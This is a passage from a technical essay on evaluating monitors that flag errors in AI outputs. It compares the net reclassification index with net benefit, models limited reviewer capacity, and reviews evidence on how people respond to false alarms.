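Anyone who ranks monitors by NRI has therefore accepted a particular trade-off between false flags and true flags, usually without knowing it. At a base rate of 5%, 19 false flags cancel one true flag under NRI. The organisation in the example would accept only nine. NRI would match its needs if an uncaught error took 100 minutes to repair instead of 50. The trade-off also changes with the base rate. If the AI system improved until only 1% of its outputs were wrong, 99 false flags would cancel one true flag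 under NRI, even though reviews and repairs took as long as before.

### When the two measures disagree

For any threshold, the formula can be rearranged as follows:

ΔNB = b × (ΔS − k × ΔF), where k = odds of the threshold / odds of the base rate

With a 10% threshold and a 5% base rate, k is (1/9) / (1/19), or about 2.1. Loosening the monitor therefore increases net benefit only if sensitivity rises more than 2.1 times as much as the false-alarm rate, whereas NRI is positive whenever sensitivity rises more than the false-alarm rate does.

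Going from the middle setting to the loose one raises sensitivity by 0.20 and the false-alarm rate by 0.10. The resulting NRI of +0.10 suggests an improvement even though net benefit falls by 0.0006, from 0.02472 to 0.02417. Net benefit falls because sensitivity rises only twice as much as the false-alarm rate. This drop is the 25-minute daily loss found earlier.

The gap can be much wider when errors are rare. Compared with having no monitor, a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has an NRI of +0.70. If 1% of outputs are wrong, it flags 8 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 outputs, along with 99 correct outputs. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.008 − 0.099 / 9 = −0.003. Finding the 8 errors saves 6 hours, but the 99 false flags waste 8 hours and 15 minutes, so the organisation would do better to switch the monitor off. At a base rate of 5%, the monitor's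 NRI would still be +0.70, but its net benefit would be +0.029, better than any of the three settings in the running example. The monitor breaks even at a base rate of about 1.4%.

When the threshold is below the base rate, NRI penalizes loosening too heavily. At a 1% threshold, reviewing everything is the best policy in the running example, and switching to it from the loose setting adds 1.8 to net benefit per 1,000 outputs. But the NRI for that switch is 0.20 − 0.85 = −0.65.

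Conflicts like these also occur in patient data. Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of markers and risk prediction models*, studied 1,938 women with suspected ovarian cancer, 28% of whom had it. Adding the tumour marker CA-125 to a basic model gave a negative NRI but an improvement on all three measures that account for the consequences of misclassification: net benefit, the weighted NRI and relative utility, which is net benefit on a different scale. These three are transformations of one another, so they always lead to the same conclusion. The supplement to Kerr and colleagues' review proves that the weighted NRI equals the change in net benefit if both use the same weights. With savings of 45 minutes for a caught error and 5 minutes for an avoided false flag, the weighted NRI for the move from middle to loose is 45 × 0.010 − 5 × 0.095 = −0.025 minutes per output,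 or 25 minutes lost per 1,000 outputs.

### What the total hides

Kerr and colleagues' main example comes from a study of 5,878 people, 209 of whom had a coronary event. The new marker measured calcium in the heart's arteries. With a single cut-off at 10% risk over five years, the NRI was +0.164, the sum of +0.191 for events and −0.027 for non-events. Non-events outnumbered events by 27 to 1, so the smaller, negative part represented more people. The marker correctly put 40 more events in the high-risk group but wrongly put 156 more non-events there too. Weighting each part by that group's share of the population changes the NRI to −0.020.

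That negative number needs as much care as the positive one. Kerr and colleagues calculated it to show the problem and do not recommend using it. When other researchers promoted a similar measure, the "absolute NRI", Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, objected that it weights both kinds of mistake equally, which makes sense only at a threshold of 50%. The 7.5% threshold in US cholesterol guidelines implies that finding one future event is worth 12.3 times as much as sparing one person unnecessary treatment. The calcium data support their objection. Of the 196 people added to the high-risk group, 40 had an event, a marginal precision of about 20%. If 10% is the right threshold for treatment, the marker raises net benefit even though it causes more misclassifications than it corrects.

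Three or more categories make the total harder still to interpret, because a move of two steps counts the same as a move of one. If a monitor sorted outputs into "accept", "quick look" and "full review", moving a serious mistake from "accept" to "quick look" would raise NRI as much as moving it to "full review". In the calcium data, with cut-offs at 3% and 10%, the non-event part was +0.023. That suggests a slight gain for healthy people, but the number of them in the high-risk group rose from 248 to 404. More of them also moved into the lowest group, which offset this increase in the calculation. Kerr and colleagues advise against using NRI with three or more categories and suggest showing how many events and non-events each model places in each category.

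### Positive results from useless information

The category-free version has a more basic flaw in that it can be positive even when the new marker carries no information. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found that this was likely when they fitted models on one dataset and calculated NRI on another, large one. They also proved, for a theoretical case, that a miscalibrated model with a useless marker gets a positive NRI. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, warn that using fresh test data, the usual protection against flattering results, does not remove this bias. Hilden and Gerds, in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, also argue that poorly calibrated models may appear advantageous.

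For example, suppose a monitor scores 1,000 outputs, giving half of them a 1% chance of error and the other half a 9% chance. Both scores are correct, so the two groups contain 5 and 45 errors. The vendor then releases a version it calls improved, which adds no new information and only exaggerates the old scores, lowering every 1% to 0.5% and raising every 9% to 15%. Of the 50 wrong outputs, 45 move up and 5 move down, for an event part of +0.80. Of the 950 correct outputs, 495 move down and 455 move up, for a non-event part of +0.04. The category-free NRI is the sum, +0.84.

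The order of the outputs is the same, so the area under the curve has not changed. At a 10% threshold, the old version correctly flagged nothing, because no output had a chance of error as high as 10%. The new version flags 500 outputs whose true chance of error is 9%, so net benefit falls from zero to −0.006. Wrong probabilities can get a better NRI than correct ones, so NRI is not a proper measure in the sense that current guidance requires.

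Even with calibrated scores, the size of a category-free NRI is hard to interpret. In four constructed cases, Kerr and colleagues added the same marker, with the same strength, to models whose areas under the curve ranged from 0.5, no better than chance, to 0.99. The marker helped the weak models much more than the strong ones, but the category-free NRI was 0.622 every time. The measure also counts tiny changes in risk as much as large ones. In the calcium data, 53% of non-events had a new risk within 1% of the old one, a difference too small to change anyone's treatment.

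Researchers still publish such figures. *Expression of nucleotide-binding oligomerization domain-like receptor protein 1*, a 2025 study of heart-attack patients, reports a category-free NRI of 0.315 for a new blood marker and interprets it as a considerable proportion of patients moving to more appropriate risk categories. Kerr and colleagues describe this misreading, and the category-free NRI doesn't even use risk categories. In the same study, adding the marker changed the average gap between the predicted risks of patients with and without the event by 0.000. The decision curves with and without the marker were similar across most thresholds, though the marker gave a modest advantage between about 10% and 35%. The decision curve, rather than the NRI, is the evidence that the marker may be of some use in that range.

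Significance tests for NRI can also mislead, because the formula that Pencina and colleagues supplied ignores the uncertainty in fitting the model. Kerr and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals instead, which come from repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the data. In the calcium example, the event part of the NRI was +0.191. The formula gave an interval from 0.125 to 0.258, while the bootstrap gave a wider one, from 0.097 to 0.286.

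### The defenders' reply

NRI's defenders concede much of this and blame the way people use the measure. *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) makes calibration a precondition for using NRI. Requiring calibration deals with the exaggerating monitor above, but the hidden cost ratio remains however good the probabilities are.

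Leening and Pencina point out that the ordinary NRI gives more weight to events when they are rare. At a 5% base rate it weights one caught error the same as 19 avoided false flags, and for serious diseases a ratio well above one to one is usually sensible. This is a fair argument for preferring it to the absolute NRI, but it doesn't justify basing the ratio on how common errors are. They advise reporting the NRI's two parts separately, so that readers can weight them to suit their own situation. Leening, Vedder and colleagues (2014) give similar advice in *Net reclassification improvement*, a guide for clinicians, and add that promising results need a follow-up analysis of decisions or cost-effectiveness.

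Pencina, Steyerberg and D'Agostino (2016), in *Net reclassification index at event rate*, offer a more mathematical defence of NRI for cases where nobody has agreed on a threshold. If the threshold is set at the base rate, NRI equals the difference between the two models' highest values of standardised net benefit (net benefit divided by the base rate). NRI then has a clear meaning, but it describes performance at a threshold that a given organisation may not use. They too find it more informative to plot standardised net benefit for both models at every threshold.

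The two camps are close in practice. Kerr and colleagues accept the separate parts of the two-category index and the weighted total, but prefer their older names. They would call the parts the changes in sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, and the weighted total the change in net benefit.

### What a monitor's buyer can learn from NRI

The total NRI is of little use to a buyer without its parts. The table shows four invented upgrades, each to a different monitor, at a base rate of 5%. All four have an NRI of +0.10.

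| Event part | Non-event part | Change in true flags per 1,000 outputs | Change in false flags per 1,000 outputs | Change in net benefit per 1,000 outputs, at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | 0 | −95 | +10.6 |
| +0.10 | 0 | +5 | 0 | +5.0 |
| +0.20 | −0.10 | +10 | +95 | −0.6 |
| +0.50 | −0.40 | +25 | +380 | −17.2 |

A buyer who has both parts can combine them with a local base rate and threshold. An upgrade that catches more errors but raises more false alarms passes if the event part is more than k times the size of the non-event part. The upgrade in the third row fails at a 5% base rate, where k is 2.1, but would pass in an office where 8% of outputs are wrong, because k is only 1.3 there. The parts are therefore useful when a vendor has tested its monitor on a collection with an unusually high share of errors. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, unlike precision,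 may carry over from such a test to the buyer's office if the outputs and errors are similar.

The total has one use, as a quick screen. When the threshold is above the base rate, k is greater than 1, so a looser setting with a negative NRI must also lower net benefit, and the buyer can reject it without further calculation. A positive NRI doesn't establish that the looser setting raises net benefit. The buyer also needs to know whether the NRI counted AI errors or patients' disease as events, because a figure based on final diagnoses partly reflects the skill of the vendor's reviewers.

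The parts also show the extra workload. At 1,000 outputs a day, the upgrade in the third row adds 105 flags, more than twice the flag budget in the running example.

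## Limited review capacity: formulas and simulations

Net benefit assumes that somebody reviews every flag. In the running example, the middle setting has the highest net benefit at a 10% threshold, but it produces 77.5 flags a day and the reviewers have time for only 48. About 30 flags would go unopened every day, and some would point to real errors. An organisation with fixed review hours therefore has to work out how much of the calculated benefit it can get.

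### Realized net benefit

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that a model can deliver when capacity is limited its realized net benefit. Their example is a hypothetical model that picks patients for intensive care. An absolute constraint is a fixed maximum, such as three free beds. Under a relative constraint, the hospital can exceed the maximum, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit but increases the penalty for each false positive.

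An absolute constraint can greatly reduce a model's benefit. Suppose the model flags ten patients, six of whom need intensive care, but only three beds are available. If staff fill the beds from these ten in no particular order, an average of 1.8 patients who need a bed will get one. The ordinary net-benefit calculation would count all six.

For an error monitor, the absolute constraint is the number of flags that reviewers can open. If they open flags in no particular order and abandon the rest, they open the same fraction of the true flags as of the false ones. Both terms of the net-benefit formula shrink by that fraction:

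realized net benefit = net benefit × reviews possible / flags raised

This holds when there are more flags than possible reviews. When there are fewer, realized net benefit equals ordinary net benefit. The table applies the formula to the running example, with at most 48 reviews a day and a 10% threshold. Net benefit is per 1,000 outputs.

| Policy | Reviews per day | Errors found per day | Net benefit without a limit | Realized net benefit |
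|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 41.5 | 22.5 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Middle, random order | 48 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 15.3 |
| Loose, random order | 48 | 10.5 | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Middle, highest scores first | 48 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 21.2 |

The limit turns the strict setting from the worst of the three into the best, unless the reviewers sort the flags. The middle setting would save 18.5 hours a day with unlimited reviewers but only 11.5 with 48 reviews in random order, compared with 15.3 for the strict setting. The last row assumes that flags between the strict and middle cut-offs all have the average 21% chance of being right, but the higher-scoring ones would probably be right somewhat more often.

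With a relative constraint, the reviews beyond normal capacity need their own penalty:

realized net benefit = (T₁ − w₁ × F₁ + T₂ − w₂ × F₂) / N

T and F are the numbers of true and false flags that reviewers open, w is the penalty for a false flag, and N is the number of outputs. Subscript 1 marks reviews within normal hours, and subscript 2 marks reviews beyond them.

Suppose the organisation can buy overtime at twice the normal cost. Each overtime review then costs as much as 10 minutes of normal review time, so the threshold for overtime is 10/50, or 20%, and the penalty for a false flag rises from 1/9 to 1/4 of the value of a true flag. If the reviewers sort the middle setting's flags and open the last 29.5 in overtime, they find about 6.1 more errors and open 23.4 more false flags. Realized net benefit rises by only about 0.3, from 21.2 to 21.5. At triple the normal cost, the threshold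 would be 30% and the overtime would reduce net benefit.

### Why overflow calls for a tighter cut-off

If reviewers open flags at random, the middle setting uses 6.5 more reviews a day than the strict one but finds 3.9 fewer errors, because every doubtful flag a reviewer opens takes the place of a better one further down the queue. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) call this cannibalization in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* and weigh it against the opposite problem, idle capacity.

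One model covers services in which an algorithm flags people who may need help. A flag makes a person more likely to ask for the service, but some flagged people never ask and some unflagged people do. When requests exceed capacity, the service picks among them at random. In one example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking without a flag and a 60% chance with one. Need is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly by need. Flagging the 40 neediest people produces 30 requests on average. If the service can handle 40 requests, it should flag 60 people to fill every slot. If it can handle only 10, it should flag 30 people, so that less needy people take fewer of the slots.

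In this example, flagging too few people reduces the need that the service meets by more than flagging too many. With 40 slots, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the total need met from 21 to 26. With 10 slots, flagging 30 people instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. The second gain is small because the algorithm ranks perfectly and because unflagged people still make many of the requests, 20% when the service flags 40 people and 28% when it flags 30. In the error-monitor example, the loss from overflow is much larger because precision falls steeply as the cut-off loosens.

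For a given algorithm, Chan and colleagues prove that the best cut-off is the looser of two. One gives the highest average need among the people who ask, and the other produces just enough requests to fill capacity. In the running example, reviewers never open an unflagged output, so average precision is highest when the monitor flags only its few most suspicious outputs. The capacity-filling cut-off is therefore always the looser one, and reviewers find the most errors when the monitor flags just enough outputs to fill their time. Chan and colleagues count the people in need whom the service reaches but leave out the cost of serving others, so an office that can use spare reviewer time elsewhere should also stop at its threshold probability.

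Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation with data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A model with an area under the curve of 0.806 outperformed one with 0.826 by up to 22.8% when each used its own best threshold. Both figures are the largest differences they found, so a typical hospital might gain less. The comparison between models shows why a buyer with few reviewers should check a monitor's performance at the flag rates those reviewers can handle. Chan and colleagues propose a version of the area under the curve, called Operational AUC, that covers only the thresholds an organisation would use given its capacity.

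They assume random order because many services work on a first-come, first-served basis or regard ranking people as unfair. AI outputs don't need to be treated equally, so an office can usually sort its flags. But reviewers who open flags as they arrive are in effect using random order, since arrival time has little to do with the chance of error. Their office needs the tighter cut-off even if its software shows a score beside every flag.

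### What another hour of review is worth

One more hour of review a day covers 12 more flags. If the reviewers already open the 48 highest-scoring flags, the next 12 lie between the strict and middle cut-offs, where marginal precision is 21%. Reviewing them would find about 2.5 more errors and save 125 minutes of repairs for 60 minutes of review. The organisation could pay up to about twice the normal hourly cost and still break even, so double-rate overtime was barely worthwhile.

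A manager who used the strict setting's overall precision of 54% would expect 6.5 errors from the same hour, overstating the hour's value by a factor of 2.6. This mistake is easy to make because reviewers see overall precision in their own records.

Extra time becomes less valuable as the reviewers work down the list. With about two and a half more hours a day, they would open all 77.5 of the middle setting's flags. The flags beyond that point have a marginal precision of 9.5%, so another hour would find 1.1 errors and save 57 minutes of repairs. With a 10% threshold, the organisation should therefore pay for about 6.5 hours of review a day, plus some slack for busy days.

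An office that opens the middle setting's flags at random would find 4.6 more errors with an extra hour of review, because each flag has a 39% chance of being right. This makes adding staff look more valuable than it would be if the office opened the highest-scoring flags first. The office could find 5.3 more errors without any extra time by opening the 48 flags with the highest scores.

When review hours are limited, time spent on a false flag may be taken from other flags. If the reviewers had nothing else to do, a false flag would waste only the 5 minutes spent reviewing it. When more flags are waiting, those 5 minutes could have gone to a flag with a 21% chance of being right, which would have saved an average of 10.4 minutes of repairs. Dividing 10.4 by the 50 minutes lost to an error gives an effective threshold of 21% instead of 10%. A strict cut-off in a busy office may therefore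 reflect a shortage of reviewer time rather than a belief among managers that errors are harmless.

### A fixed cut-off or a daily list

The reviewers in the running example could replace the fixed cut-off with a top-k list, which contains the k highest-scoring outputs in a period. Here, the list would contain 48 outputs each day.

If each output is flagged independently with the same probability, the strict cut-off leaves an average of 7 of the 48 daily reviews unused, while only about half a flag a day exceeds the limit. With the list, reviewers use all 48 reviews and find about 1.4 more errors a day.

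How much good the reviewers do then depends on the quality of the ranking. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of hospital readmissions with data from a UCLA hospital. In its example, a health-care provider sees the two patients with the highest predicted risk each day, and patients already chosen drop off the list. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* reports the results. Two models led the provider to see about the same number of patients, but the one with an area under the curve of 0.85 anticipated many more readmissions than the one with 0.73 and saved more money after subtracting the provider's costs.

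A list of constant length works less well when the base rate changes. Suppose only 20 of the day's 1,000 outputs are wrong. The strict cut-off would produce about 29 flags, so a list of 48 would include about 19 more from the band between the strict and middle cut-offs. Only 9.3% of the flags in that band would be right, just below the 10% threshold.

On a day with 100 errors, the strict cut-off would produce 63 flags with a precision of 71%. The list would still contain only 48 outputs, so reviewers would leave unopened 15 flags that passed the strict cut-off, with no sign that anything had changed. Counting the outputs above a fixed cut-off would reveal the surge.

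An office can combine the two methods by reviewing flags in order, starting with those most likely to be errors, and stopping when time runs out or the chance of error falls below the threshold. It should also record how many flags above the threshold nobody opened, to judge whether it needs more reviewers.

A daily list also has to wait until the day's outputs are complete. If outputs need checking within minutes, the office can use past scores to set a cut-off and flag each output that scores above it. For 48 reviews out of 1,000 outputs, the cut-off would be the score that 4.8% of past outputs exceeded, or slightly higher to leave room for busy days. The number of flags will drift if the outputs or the monitor change, so the office has to update the cut-off from time to time.

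### Simulations of hospital alerts

In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) used this method to set cut-offs in a study of two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Canada. They wanted doctors to discuss goals of care, such as whether to attempt resuscitation, with more of the patients who were likely to die within a year. Such discussions do little harm but take time, so Taseen and Ethier tied the risk cut-off to the share of admissions that would trigger an alert. They used 10% as the reference figure and considered 5% to 20% reasonable.

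Taseen and Ethier tested four prediction models on 22,034 hospital stays. In 3,773 of these the patient died within a year of admission, and in 69% of those stays doctors had already recorded the patient's wishes about resuscitation. An alert adds nothing when those wishes are already recorded, so Taseen and Ethier counted how many alerts it took to get one more recorded decision than under usual care. It took between 5.4 and 10.9 alerts, depending on the model. From their figures, it would have taken about 19 if patients had been chosen at random. These are best-case numbers, because they assumed in the simulation that every alert led to a discussion.

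The same correction applies to error monitors. If users would have noticed a third of the flagged errors anyway, the strict setting's 41.5 daily flags would lead to 15 additional corrections instead of 22.5. The organisation would then need 2.8 flags for each additional correction rather than 1.8.

Because available time determined the cut-off, Taseen and Ethier could not also use it to infer how harmful a missed discussion was. They instead estimated the trade-off from doctors' existing behaviour, comparing how often doctors recorded the wishes of patients who died within a year and of those who did not. By that standard, only two of the four models improved net benefit over usual care, although all four had an area under the curve between 0.79 and 0.86. One weakness is that the standard treats the doctors' current balance as the right one, although the alerts were meant to change it.

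Late alerts can be as useless as unopened ones. Researchers at Stanford Hospital simulated a similar alert, which prompts staff to offer advance care planning, a conversation about the care that a seriously ill patient would want. They created 5,000 simulated days, averaging 9.4 admissions each, by drawing repeatedly from 178 patients whose suitability for advance care planning a palliative-care nurse had judged. They measured benefit as savings in health-care costs and compared each scenario with a best case in which every correct alert led to a conversation.

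With time for one conversation a day, the hospital got just under half of the best-case benefit. Each additional daily conversation added less, and five a day came very close to the best case. Delays caused a separate loss because patients could be discharged before their conversation took place, and 57% of hospital stays lasted three days or less. If a conversation took an average of two days to complete, the benefit fell to about 75% of the best case, and at four days it fell to 62.5%. When the researchers combined a limit of three conversations a day with a two-day average delay and a 10% refusal rate, the hospital got 66% of the best-case benefit.

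They also tested a follow-up service for patients who left before anyone spoke to them. Reaching half of these patients saved more than adding one daily slot in the hospital, whatever the starting capacity. Similarly, an organisation that can recall or correct AI outputs after release may do more good that way than by adding a few extra reviews before release.

The Stanford simulation probably understates the effect of limited staff time. Its daily limit applied only to correct alerts, as if staff could recognise and dismiss false ones without spending any time on them. In the running example, a false flag takes as long to review as a true one, and the strict setting's false flags use 19 of the 48 available reviews.

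An organisation can run this kind of simulation on its own records before hiring anyone. In a tutorial for APLUS, a tool for simulating such workflows, the developers test three models for detecting narrowed arteries in the legs. They use data on 4,452 patients with known diagnoses and simulate 500 days with an average of 35 patients a day. They vary how many patients a nursing team can follow up each day and, in a separate workflow, the probability that a doctor reads an alert.

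### AI flags for errors in food benefits

In the Stanford and Sherbrooke simulations, an alert identifies a patient. A flag can also direct the reviewer to the suspected mistake, which changes how long the review takes and how often it succeeds. This difference explains much of the result in Chohlas-Wood's simulation of US food-benefit cases, where review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining AI flags with risk scores.

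Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on government audit records from 2022 and 2023 and tested both approaches on records from 2024. With risk scores alone, reviewers start with the riskiest case and check selected parts of it, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors in it. With AI flags, the reviewer checks one specific discrepancy in 5 minutes and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error. The simulated AI tool flags 80% of the errors visible in the case file, and 80% of its flags are correct. In the combined approach, reviewers check the flags first, in order of case risk, and then search the unflagged cases.

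The goal was to bring a state's payment error rate below 6%, the level at which a 2025 law makes states pay part of the benefit costs. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above that level, the combined approach brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Flags alone failed in the other eight because some errors, such as unreported income from a job, leave no trace in the file. A larger flag budget would not help reviewers find these errors, because the monitor cannot detect them.

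The seven-fold difference in cost is a median over the 25 jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combined approach reached the target. Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | How many times as much risk scores alone cost |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | About 7 |
| Checking a flag takes 2.5 minutes | 8.0 |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 |
| An ordinary check takes 5 minutes | 3.5 |
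| An ordinary check takes 20 minutes | 14.0 |
| An ordinary check succeeds 80% of the time | 2.8 |
| An ordinary check succeeds 90% of the time | 2.5 |
| The risk model's typical area under the curve is 0.95 instead of 0.77 | 4.0 to 4.7 |
| The risk model identifies every case with an error | 3.0 |

In every test, the combined approach remained cheaper in most jurisdictions. Even a risk model that identified exactly which cases contained errors did not eliminate that advantage, because reviewers still had to search each case for the mistake. A monitor that points to the doubtful statement or number may therefore save more review time than one that ranks whole outputs slightly better.

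Chohlas-Wood also varied the AI tool's detection rate. When the tool flagged 60% of the visible errors instead of 80%, flags alone were enough in 17 jurisdictions and the combined approach was enough in 25. Changing which types of error the tool could detect had a bigger effect on flags alone, which were then enough in as few as 14 jurisdictions or as many as all 27.

None of the tests varied the precision of the flags alone. But halving precision from 80% to 40% doubles the number of flags for each real error, which adds as much review time as doubling the minutes per flag. The 10-minute test can therefore serve as a rough check, and it suggests that risk scores alone would cost about four times as much as the combined approach at 40% precision. The true figure could be lower, because the simulated reviewers never search a flagged case for other errors, so with more false flags, fewer cases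 would get an ordinary check.

Chohlas-Wood did not test precision much below 40%. The peer-review monitor described earlier had a precision of only about 10% to 14% when it flagged 5% of comments. Its task was different, but the contrast shows how much depends on the assumed 80%. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with human assessments of real case files and then running pilots, because AI's ability to find these errors remains largely unproven.

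### Whether to review the likeliest errors first

So far, the best use of limited time has been to open the outputs most likely to be wrong. That is right only if all errors do similar harm, take similar time to review and are equally easy to correct. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by a broader score:

review value = risk × repairability × impact / cost

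Risk is the chance that the output is wrong. Repairability, scored from 0 to 1, is how readily a reviewer could correct the error with the available evidence. Impact is the harm the error would do, and cost is the effort the review takes.

For example, suppose one output has a 60% chance of error, but reviewers correct only one in five such errors and need 15 minutes per review. Another has a 25% chance of error, and reviewers correct nine in ten and need 5 minutes. An uncaught error takes 50 minutes to repair in either case. Reviewing the riskier output saves an average of 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 = 6 minutes of repairs for 15 minutes of work, so it isn't worth doing. Reviewing the other saves an average of 0.25 × 0.9 × 50 = 11.25 minutes for 5 minutes of work.

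If impact and cost are in the same units, a review is worthwhile when its review value is above 1. If an error wastes 50 minutes, a review takes 5 minutes and review always repairs the error, the risk must be above 10%, which is the threshold in the running example. The score therefore extends the threshold rule to outputs that differ in impact, cost or chance of repair as well as risk. When reviews take different amounts of time, working down the ranking may not fill the available hours perfectly, but the loss is small if each review takes a small part of the day.

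Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and half contained errors the researchers had introduced. With a 20% budget, a reviewer could open 144 answers. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. No method could have left less than 60.0%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers.

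The two rankings selected different errors. Ranking by risk left 0.881 of the wrong answers exposed after repair, and ranking by review value left 0.716. Reviewers could repair about 43 wrong answers with the risk ranking and about 102 with the review-value ranking. When Park and colleagues reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, the base rate in the running example, the proportions left exposed fell to 0.632 and 0.551.

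These results come from a synthetic benchmark in which no person reviewed anything. Park and colleagues assigned repairability and impact by type of error:

| Type of error | Assumed repairability | Assumed impact | Share left unreviewed when ranking by review value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
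| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

Separate rules decided whether a repair succeeded, but these also depended on the type of error. They counted every changed number as repairable, but no distorted scope or wrong conclusion. A ranking that favours repairable types will do well on a test that gives credit only for repairing those types. The size of the advantage also depends on the assumed values. When Park and colleagues raised both components of repairability by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The ranking that favours repairable types then left 0.888 of the wrong answers exposed, compared with 0.881 for ranking by risk.

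Ranking by review value also left more serious errors in place. When Park and colleagues weighted the unreviewed errors by impact, the remaining share was 0.668, compared with 0.549 under the risk ranking. The reviewers opened nearly all the answers with changed numbers, which had the lowest impact, and none of those with a distorted scope. An organisation that adopted these weights could correct small numerical errors while misleading claims reached its users.

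A reviewer may also be able to prevent harm without repairing the error, by withholding the answer or passing it to a specialist. The benchmark counts neither. Repairability should then mean the chance that a review prevents the harm by any available means. By that definition, a scope error that takes a long time to rewrite would score much higher than the 0.09 in the table if the answer can be withheld quickly.

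Differences in impact may be easier to estimate than repairability, and an organisation can allow for them by setting several thresholds, as described earlier. In *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs*, Rogers, Boussina and colleagues (2023) did this for sepsis alerts, choosing a separate threshold for each of 16 diagnostic categories. In claims data from a California hospital system, the extra cost of sepsis varied widely with a patient's main diagnosis, up to about $85,000 per patient. With powerful prediction models, separate thresholds could save US Medicare and Medicaid an estimated $4.6 billion of the $5.2 billion that sepsis cases add to their costs each year.

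That estimate is very optimistic, because the basic calculation assumes that treatment prompted by an alert avoids the whole extra cost of sepsis. The optimisation also doesn't limit the number of alerts. With a shared flag budget, all the categories would draw on the same reviewers, and the office should shift reviews between categories until the last review in each prevents about the same harm per minute of review.

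An organisation can collect the figures for such a ranking by recording how long each of its reviews takes, whether the reviewer prevented the error from doing harm, and how serious the error was. Until it has enough records, ranking by risk within a few broad severity levels is safer than multiplying numbers that nobody has measured.

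## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms

So far, the running example has assumed that reviewers correct every error they open. But they may miss some, and how many they miss may depend on how many of the flags they review are false. Experiments can test this because the experimenter controls how accurate the alarms are.

### The reviewer's own criterion

The evidence behind a flag is often unclear, so the reviewer has to decide how much doubt is enough to change the output. In signal-detection theory, this threshold is the reviewer's criterion. A reviewer with a stricter criterion leaves more errors in place but spoils fewer correct outputs.

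Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated an alarm and the person who answers it as a single detection system. Designers usually choose the cut-off that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this cut-off does not give the best results for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's strategy interacts with the alarm's cut-off. They concluded that designers could improve that performance a lot by tuning the alarm to the person's workload.

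The best criterion for the person depends on the alarm's precision. If leaving an error and spoiling a correct output are equally bad, a reviewer should change a flagged output when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − precision) / precision

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the output is wrong than if it is correct. The table applies this rule to a reviewer whose own judgement has an area under the curve of 0.92. It assumes the evidence is normally distributed and independent of the monitor's score.

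| What the reviewer opens | Share that is wrong | Likelihood ratio needed | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict flags | 54% | 0.84 | 86% | 18% |
| Middle flags | 39% | 1.6 | 78% | 11% |
| Loose flags | 22% | 3.6 | 64% | 5% |
| Every output | 5% | 19 | 32% | 0.7% |
| Outputs the strict setting leaves unflagged | 2.9% | 34 | 22% | 0.3% |

This imaginary reviewer corrects a smaller share of true flags as precision falls, even without being tired or careless. With enough time to open every flag, the reviewer would correct 19.4 errors a day at the strict setting, 23.4 at the middle one and 25.7 at the loose one. Going from middle to loose adds 105 reviews and 10 true flags but only 2.3 corrections, because the reviewer becomes more sceptical of all flags, including the true ones. That is about 2% of the extra reviews, far below the 10% threshold. Going from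 strict to middle adds 4 corrections for 36 extra reviews, or 11%, which is just above the threshold. Showing the score beside each flag could prevent some of this loss, since reviewers could then be sceptical of only the doubtful flags.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to answer alarms slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had people do a tracking task while responding to warnings of varying precision. Responses were quick at high precision and mostly slow at low precision. At intermediate precision, responses split into a fast group and a slow group. These strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer, so responding slowly to poor warnings was a sensible use of attention.

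Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while checking containers in a simulated chemical plant. A red light went on for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The base rate of faults varied between groups, so the alarm's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The students practised with feedback, and the experimenters then told them the alarm's exact record. The students could not check whether an alarm was true.

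By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were 10% precise acted on only about 16% of them. Students whose alarms were 70% or 90% precise acted on almost all of them. Of the 35 students with a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all. A right response earned as many points as a wrong one lost, so the best strategy was to ignore every alarm when precision was below 50% and act on every alarm when it was above.

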